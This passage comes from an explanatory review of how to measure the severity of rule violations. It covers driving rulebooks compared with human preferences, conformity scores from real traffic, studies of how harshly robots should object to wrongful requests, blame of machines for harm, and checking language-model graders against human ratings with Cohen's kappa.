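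Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. In one pair, the car hit a pedestrian in one case and a vehicle in the other. Logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable, while the rulebook and 29 of 34 people ranked hitting the vehicle as more reasonable. That mistake lowers a method's accuracy no more than a mistake about a parked car. Although the random forest has the higher accuracy, Helou and colleagues consider the rulebook arguably better in the cases that matter most. The five dissenting people may have misread the video, since the simulator didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened.

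### Tuning the priorities and the metrics

*ScenicRules* also looks for the best order of its rule groups in each scenario, always keeping the safety-critical group first. The fixed order scores 80.97% on the whole dataset. Accuracy rises to 85.08% when the search can swap only neighbouring groups, and to 85.97% when it can swap any two, the same as trying every possible order.

Some of that gain is probably luck. A scenario has about 18 pairs on average, and the four remaining groups can be ordered in 24 ways, so the best order for a scenario may partly fit chance patterns in its answers. *ScenicRules* describes no test of the chosen orders on fresh pairs. In the exhaustive search, even the best order for every scenario gets 14% of pairs wrong, so reordering these groups can't remove most of the disagreement.

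Some changes to the metrics affected the results much more than others. The usual clearance score for vehicles is the worst shortfall during the drive. Replacing it with the sum of all shortfalls changed the preferred drive in only six pairs and left accuracy almost the same, at 80.92%. This effect is much smaller than the speed-limit example might suggest. Judging whether a car is on the correct side of the road by its centre instead of its whole outline changed the preferred drive in 69 pairs and lowered accuracy to 78.95%.

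A third change affected how the rulebook classifies another vehicle as in front, to the left or to the right. It altered only 23 preferences, but in 251 cases it changed which rule settled the comparison. A rulebook's preference between two drives can therefore match people's preference but rest on a different reason, which matters if the car's choices have to be explained.

Like GenEth's test against ethicists, these comparisons test only which option is better, not by how much. Helou and colleagues come closer to testing degree by comparing each learned model's confidence with how strongly people agreed about a pair. The correlation was 0.66 for logistic regression and 0.73 for the random forest. But agreement doesn't measure severity either. Everyone might agree that driving at 47 km/h in a 45 km/h zone is worse than driving at 46, although the difference is trivial.

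The dataset also covers only two small maps in sunny weather. It has no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users never react to the car.

### What drivers actually do

Another way to calibrate a metric is to measure how far people depart from a rule in practice. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, did this with the Waymo Open Motion dataset, which contains 103,354 twenty-second recordings of traffic in six US cities. They gave each driver a conformity score from 0 to 1, where 1 means full compliance.

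The score for following distance is based on the recommendation to stay three seconds behind the vehicle in front. It is the actual gap divided by the distance the car would cover in three seconds, so a gap of 8.5 m where the rule requires 9 m scores 0.94. The score for speed is the limit divided by the car's speed, so driving at 50 km/h in a 45 km/h zone scores 0.9.

The average compliance score was 0.867 for distance and 0.967 for speed. Just over half of drivers kept the full distance, and more than 60% kept to the speed limit. If half of drivers kept the full distance, the rest averaged about 0.73, or a gap of roughly 2.2 seconds. By a similar calculation, drivers who broke the speed limit exceeded it by about 9% on average.

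For a speeding driver, the speed score is the limit divided by the driver's speed, so a score of 0.75 means driving 33% above the limit. Few drivers scored below 0.75, and Bogdoll and colleagues incorrectly take this to mean that people usually drive no more than 25% above the limit. The scale also compresses the worst violations. Going from the limit to 33% above it lowers the score by 0.25, while going from there to four times the limit lowers it by only another 0.5.

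Bogdoll and colleagues say that society accepts slight rule-bending, but they measured only what drivers did. People often do things that they would criticise in others, and a driver may be close to the car ahead because it has just cut in. The conformity scores therefore measure how widely drivers follow these norms, not how strongly people hold them.

Enforcement affects behaviour too. Bogdoll and colleagues expected more speeding than they found, and they suggest that heavy penalties may explain the difference. If so, a program that learned its tolerances from this dataset would treat tailgating as more acceptable than speeding partly because the authorities police it less. To find out what people accept, researchers would need to show them gaps of one, two and three seconds between cars and ask how much they approve of each.

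### Matching a robot's response to the violation

A robot that objects to a violation needs a severity score to decide how strongly to object. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, tested whether people want the strength of the objection to match the seriousness of the request. In their videos, the robot Pepper teaches two students the game Battleship. One student leaves the room, and the other asks Pepper to give a hint or to check whether the absent student's wallet has money in it. Pepper replies with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...?") or a rebuke that calls the request wrong.

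Each of the 58 participants watched all four combinations and rated the harshness of the reply from 0 (not harsh enough) to 100 (too harsh), with 50 as ideal. The numbers in the table are Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the ratings are if the verdict is true than if it is false. Values below 3 are weak evidence.

| Request | Mild question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint | About right (1.4) | Too harsh (about 89,000) |
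| Looking in the wallet | Not harsh enough (2.7) | About right (3.0) |

All four verdicts fit the idea that the reply should match the request, but only one has strong support. The robot also became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked someone for wanting a hint. Underreacting to the wallet request had no clear drawback, so Jackson and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of mildness. They describe the ideal response as proportional to the violation, but testing two requests and two replies can't show how much harsher the reply to a worse request should be, only that it should be harsher.

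Likeability clearly fell for only one of the two mismatches, a narrower result than Wen and Williams later cited. Their formula for rebukes treats the two mismatches differently once it includes embarrassment. Overstating and understating the severity by the same amount lose the same moral value, but overstating it also embarrasses the offender more. The formula adds up this embarrassment over all the observers. Wen and Williams point out that this is too simple, because the difference between 2 and 12 observers probably matters more than that between 102 and 112.

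A later experiment, *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024), used more requests and replies. In it, 31 people from the researchers' university community each played a member of a team building a circuit. While a teammate was out of the room, participants asked a robot for the teammate's payment code (5.86), help cheating on the task (5.18), agreement that the teammate was incompetent (5.10) or help with a harmless prank (3.78). The numbers in parentheses are participants' ratings of how wrong each request was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

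The robot gave four different replies to each request, and participants also rated each reply from 1 to 7. On the fit scale, a 4 means the reply was as harsh as the request deserved, and lower numbers mean it was too polite.

| Reply | Harshness | Fit | Effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt refusal | 4.95 | 4.02 | 5.32 | 5.11 |
| Familiar, passive-aggressive remark | 3.27 | 3.30 | 4.12 | 4.62 |
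| Vague surprise | 2.93 | 2.89 | 3.65 | 4.62 |
| Formal apology and reminder of the rules | 2.19 | 2.77 | 5.00 | 5.85 |

The request and the reply each affected the fit ratings, but the effect of one did not depend on the other. If people judge fit by comparing how harsh the reply was with how wrong the request was, the two effects should add up, as they do here. Mott and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic in taking this result as a failure to support their hypothesis about proportionality. Jackson and colleagues found the same pattern on a similar scale and counted it in favour of their hypothesis. If the effects add exactly, the blunt refusal would score about 3.5 for the payment code (slightly too polite) and 4.7 for the prank (too harsh).

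More surprisingly, people rated the formal reply the most appropriate on average for all four requests, even though they also rated it as too polite for what the requests deserved. Mott and colleagues recommend "bounded proportionality", in which a robot gives a blunt refusal when money or cheating is involved and a formal reminder for social offences. A robot would still need to estimate severity, but only to choose within a narrow range of direct, formal replies.

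### Blaming machines for worse outcomes

People also judge violations by robots. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reviews experiments by Malle and colleagues in which roughly 60–70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents for breaking moral norms. It is less clear whether that blame rises with the seriousness of what happened.

In Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues' *The Blame Game*, 206 people in the UK read about six traffic emergencies, such as a child running into the road. Each ended in a near miss, an accident with damage to property, or an accident that also injured someone. Half the participants read that a human was driving and half that the car was fully autonomous. Blame rose with the severity of the outcome, and people blamed the autonomous system more than the human driver only if there was an accident.

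In the one exception, passengers crossed in front of a stopped bus, and people blamed the human more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people expect computers to react quickly but expect humans to be better at anticipating trouble. This explanation would fit the path model of blame, but the experiment did not test it.

*Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?* (Hong, Wang and Lanz, 2020) compared human and AI drivers in accidents that the victim either survived or died in. Stuart and Kneer's review reports that people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and that the gap was wider when the harm was worse.

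Stuart and Kneer's own experiment suggests the opposite. They told 513 people about a human, a group or a robot that knowingly risked causing substantial harm. Average judgments of wrongness and blame were similar for all three, but people blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer think people may sense the danger of letting the humans behind the robot escape blame. The difference may be partly because Zhang and colleagues asked about blame for the "driver/controller", and some participants may have had the car's makers in mind.

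*How Humans Judge Machines*, which analyses dozens of experiments in the United States, concludes that people judge machines mainly by the harm they cause, but judge humans by both harm and intention. If so, a metric based on consequences should match judgments of machines better than judgments of humans. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains that the underlying model predicts each wrongness rating from people's ratings of harm and intention. Because the model uses perceived harm, an objective measure such as impact energy might predict people's judgments less well.

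Zhang, Hong, Stuart and their colleagues all varied the outcome instead of the size of the violation. A car that swerves and hits a parked vehicle may have broken the rules no more seriously than one that narrowly misses it. Their results show how people respond to harm by machines, but not whether people would blame the delivery robot more for passing someone at 0.2 m than at 0.9 m if nobody was hurt.

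### Language models as judges

For rules without a physical scale, such as "be polite", a designer may ask a language model to grade how badly an act breaks them. The designer then has to check the model's grades against human ones, and the result depends on the options people were given.

The DriveCritic dataset required a preference between two trajectories even when both were safe and almost equivalent, such as creeping forward slowly and standing still. The later *DriveJudge* (2026), which evaluates driving with models that process both images and text, removes such pairs, arguing that forcing a choice between them adds noise. Removing them makes it easier to tell good judges from bad ones, but it also raises agreement figures. In the Reasonable Crowd data, keeping only the pairs on which over 90% of people agreed would raise the older rulebook's agreement from 78.4% to 86.8% without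 any improvement in the rulebook. Letting people answer "about equal" would avoid the noise and keep the hard cases.

Turning grades into pass or fail creates the opposite problem, because it hides differences that people do see. Suppose people and two language models grade the severity of the same five passes by the delivery robot on a scale from 1 to 6. The grades here are invented.

| Distance | People | Model A | Model B |
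|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 m | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 m | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.3 m | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.1 m | 5 | 6 | 4 |

If a grade of 3 or more counts as a fail, Model B matches human judgments in all five cases and Model A in only four. But Model A ranks severity better, which the pass-or-fail comparison doesn't show. It puts the cases in the same order as people do, for a rank correlation of 1, and its grades are always one point too harsh, which a designer can correct by subtracting 1. Model B's rank correlation with people is 0.6, and it rates passing at 0.5 m as worse than passing at 0.1 m.

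A high rate of agreement can also mean very little when violations are rare. If 90% of a robot's actions comply, a model that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time and never catches a violation. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each judge passes an action. Both are 0.9 for the model that passes everything, so its kappa is 0. A weighted version of kappa suits grades better, because it penalises a model more for confusing a 1 with a 5 than a 1 with a 2. The designer has to choose those penalties, and so decide how much worse one grade is than another.
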